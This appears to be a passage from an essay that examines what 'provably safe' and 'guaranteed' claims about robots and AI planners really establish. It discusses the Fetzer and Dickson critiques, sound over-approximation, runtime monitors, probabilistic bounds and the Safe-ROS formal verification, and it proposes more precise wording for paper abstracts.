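Barwise reports two further replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. This argument is strong for a chip, because engineers design gates to match the description, but much weaker for a kitchen robot, which has to judge from a camera whether a lid is on and may encounter a child, whom nobody designed to fit the model. Dobson and Randell criticised both sides, accusing supporters of verification of overselling it and Fetzer of confusing why a program works with the evidence that it does.

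Barwise warns against the "Fallacy of Identification", which is mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it represents. In his view, a theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits it. Usually nobody can prove the fit, but experience can provide good evidence for it. The same applies to the robot proofs, so experiments are still necessary after a proof.

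Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter reply in *Fetzer*. Verification compares a program with a specification, and if the specification is true of everything, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This example refutes the claim that programs running on real hardware are impossible to verify. It also shows how little "verified" means to a buyer who hasn't seen the specification, since an unsafe robot would also meet this one.

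### The same dispute about AI

Andrew Dickson raised similar doubts in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs about AI will at best cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, he says engineers had a guarantee that the software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, quotes and answers Dickson's doubts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

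Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that could really happen, which is called sound over-approximation. For example, a model can correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value.

The coffee robot's model could similarly allow a child to run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the child can cover 1.5 metres before it does. The robot must therefore start braking at a distance of at least 1.5 metres, plus its own stopping distance and the half-metre in the house rule. It doesn't need to predict where the child will run, but it would hardly move in a narrow hallway with a child in it. Somebody also has to establish that the child can't run faster than 3 metres a second, and the child can still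 run into the robot after it has stopped.

Dickson also objected that supporters of the approach expect to prove failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero rate. Ammann likewise lists weaker guarantees, such as a proof that an event has at most a 1 percent chance of happening.

Ammann also recommends runtime monitors, programs that compare measurements with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller if the two diverge. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approved of the monitoring but wrote that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The objection is to the word "guarantee", and it holds if the word means that nothing can go wrong. But the word can also mean that a property holds under certain assumptions,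 in which case a monitor is useful because it can detect when an assumption fails.

### Proofs, assumptions and the word "safe"

Fetzer and Dickson don't claim to have found mistakes in proofs. Barwise describes an earlier critique of the proofs themselves, a 1979 article in which DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are so long and boring that nobody checks them the way mathematicians check each other's work. Computers now do much of that checking. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof of any length.

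Most of Fetzer's and Dickson's objections no longer apply once a paper states its assumptions, as in "If the lid detector is right and the motor skills work as described, the robot doesn't leave the kitchen before the lid is on." This wording doesn't imply that deduction alone can establish what a physical machine will do. Experiments are still needed to test whether the detector is right.

However, stating the assumptions doesn't make the word "safe" accurate. "Given correct sensing and movement, the robot is provably safe" is still false in the case of the scalded child. The claim has to state both the assumptions and the exact property that the researchers proved, and a paper can get one right without the other.

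### Grading the guarantee

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses three levels for systems that learn by trial and error. The table applies these levels to language-model planners, which the survey doesn't cover.

| Level | What it provides | Comparable planner |
|---|---|---|
| Soft constraints | The system learns or is told to avoid unsafe actions, with no guarantee | A language model with the rules in its prompt |
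| Probabilistic guarantee | A probability limits how often the system may fail | KnowNo |
| Hard guarantee | The system takes only actions that pass a proof-based check | The shield in *SafeTap* |

Krasowski and colleagues reserve "provably safe" for hard guarantees that apply during both training and use. They call a state safe if it satisfies every specification. Their check approves an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and, unless the run ends there, has at least one approved action. The check may reject harmless actions but must never approve an unsafe one. By induction, a robot that starts in a safe state with an approved action can stay safe for the whole run by taking only approved actions.

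This definition is stricter than most uses of "provably safe". It requires a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior of the real system, and Krasowski and colleagues say the method can't be used without one. They classify an approach as probabilistic if it builds its model from sampled data. Hafez and colleagues estimate the error bounds for their obstacle check from 600 recorded steps, so its "rigorous" guarantee could count as probabilistic unless the bounds hold.

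Even a hard guarantee can allow injuries. Krasowski and colleagues report that researchers often weaken the specification to "legal or passive safety", which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. If a child runs into a stationary robot, the robot has satisfied such a specification, although the child may be hurt.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that proving a robot safe in every possible situation is impractical. They propose proving instead that the remaining risk is below a limit:

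E[f(x)] < θ

Here x is a scenario, f(x) is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and θ is the limit. The average E is taken over the scenarios the robot will meet. Their examples of unsafe events are collisions, falls and excessive contact forces, which are much closer to injury than breaking a rule about the order of rooms is.

This wording prompts readers to ask what the limit is and which event it applies to. He and colleagues cite limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. At 10⁻⁴ per item, a warehouse robot that moved 5,000 items a day would fail about once every two days. That might be tolerable if the failure were a dropped parcel, but not if it were a blow to a worker's head. KnowNo's bound has the same form, with a limit θ of 15 percent on the chance of a wrong plan. "Provable probabilistic safety" without a number could therefore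 describe a very unreliable robot.

Such a proof would still depend on how well the modelled scenarios match real ones. He and colleagues present their proposal as a research programme, not as something today's robots have achieved.

A single label also hides differences between the parts of a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Safety Chip would be near the top of the verifier scale, since the program blocks every action that breaks a formula. It would be only about halfway up the specification scale, since its specification is a list of rules for a limited set of properties. A buyer would learn more from these grades than from the word "guaranteed", but only with an explanation of the scales.

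### A monitor that believes the robot has stopped

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) shows how far careful wording can narrow a claim. Its four-wheeled robot inspects a simulated nuclear store using conventional navigation software, with no language model. A separate monitor reads the robot's LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, and sends a stop signal when an obstacle is too close.

The written requirement is that the robot "must stop immediately" when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The formula they verified is

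G (too_close → F stopped)

The formula means that whenever "too close" is true, "stopped" is true then or later. The verification tool can't express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". At half a metre a second, the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. A robot that hit a barrel and stopped a minute later would still satisfy the formula.

The propositions also refer to the monitor's "beliefs", a technical term for the facts stored in its program. The proof shows that if the monitor believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. The monitor records "stopped" straight after issuing the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. A second proof covers a simplified model of the software that passes commands to the motors. It shows that a stop request replaces any speed command with zero.

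Benjumea and colleagues state clearly that the guarantees apply primarily to the monitor's "internal decision-making process" and don't account for sensing errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors. They also tested the whole robot in a laboratory by moving cones and barrels into its path, and report that it stopped in all cases. These tests provide evidence about physical stopping that the proof doesn't, but they don't give the number of trials.

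### What a safety case adds

Song and colleagues describe safety cases as structured arguments that a system poses an acceptably low risk. A safety case for the coffee robot would begin with a claim about a particular place, for instance that the risk of the robot injuring anyone in this care home is acceptably low. It would then divide the claim into parts and give evidence for each.

| Part of the argument | Possible evidence |
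|---|---|
| The rules cover the dangers in this home | A hazard analysis, and trials with staff and residents |
| The formulas mean what the rules mean | Independent review, and example plans that should pass or fail |
| Every plan satisfies the formulas | The proof |
| The robot detects lids and people correctly | Error rates measured in similar homes |
| The arm and wheels carry out the plan correctly | Measured movements and stopping distances |
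| The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of injuries, compared with an agreed limit |

The proof supports one row, and a weak row elsewhere can undermine the whole case.

A safety case also has to cover whether the system's parts fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two backup components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent detectors that each miss a person once in 1,000 times would both miss the person once in a million. In Safe-ROS, the navigation software and the monitor use the same LiDAR, so a dirty sensor could blind both at once. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the shared hardware and say a final version should separate the two systems.

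They also list what their own safety argument lacks, including a definition of safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. They point out that stopping isn't always safe, because the robot may stop somewhere hazardous. A care-home robot that stopped in a doorway during a fire could block the way out.

### Two claims from abstracts, rewritten

An abstract has no room for a safety case, but it can name the property, the object the researchers checked, the main assumptions and the evidence. Hafez and colleagues, whose abstract offers "rigorous safety guarantees against unsafe behaviors", could write:

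> The safety layer provably keeps the robot outside every obstacle at each time step, whatever GPT-4o commands. The proof assumes that the obstacles are stationary, the robot senses them completely, the error bounds are valid and the brakes work. In N simulated runs, the robot hit nothing.

The abstract of *Safe-ROS* contains the claim "We verify that the agent meets the safety requirement". Benjumea and colleagues could replace it with:

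> Model checking shows that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle within 5 cm, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. The robot will stop in time only if the LiDAR readings are correct and the signal and brakes are fast enough. In N laboratory trials, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within 5 cm.

In both cases, the new wording also reveals a gap in the evidence, because the researchers would have to fill in N, which neither paper reports.

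The more exact wording is longer: the first claim grows from 6 words to 41 and the second from 9 to 57. The *Safe-ROS* abstract has about 240 words, so the second change would make it about a fifth longer. Benjumea and colleagues could offset more than half of that increase by cutting a sentence that lists their criteria for success.

The loss of clarity is harder to judge. "Stationary obstacles" is easy to understand, but "valid error bounds" means little to a care-home manager, and a reader faced with several conditions may skip them all. Researchers searching for work on provable safety might also miss a paper that doesn't use the phrase "provably safe", although its authors could list it as a keyword. An experiment like the one proposed for the care-home robot could test whether the longer wording helps people predict what might go wrong.

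A title has room for the property and perhaps one assumption. Hafez and colleagues called their paper *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*. "Keeping LLM-Controlled Robots Clear of Stationary Obstacles via Reachability Analysis" would be one word longer and would include both the property and the assumption that matters most in a busy hallway, that the obstacles don't move.
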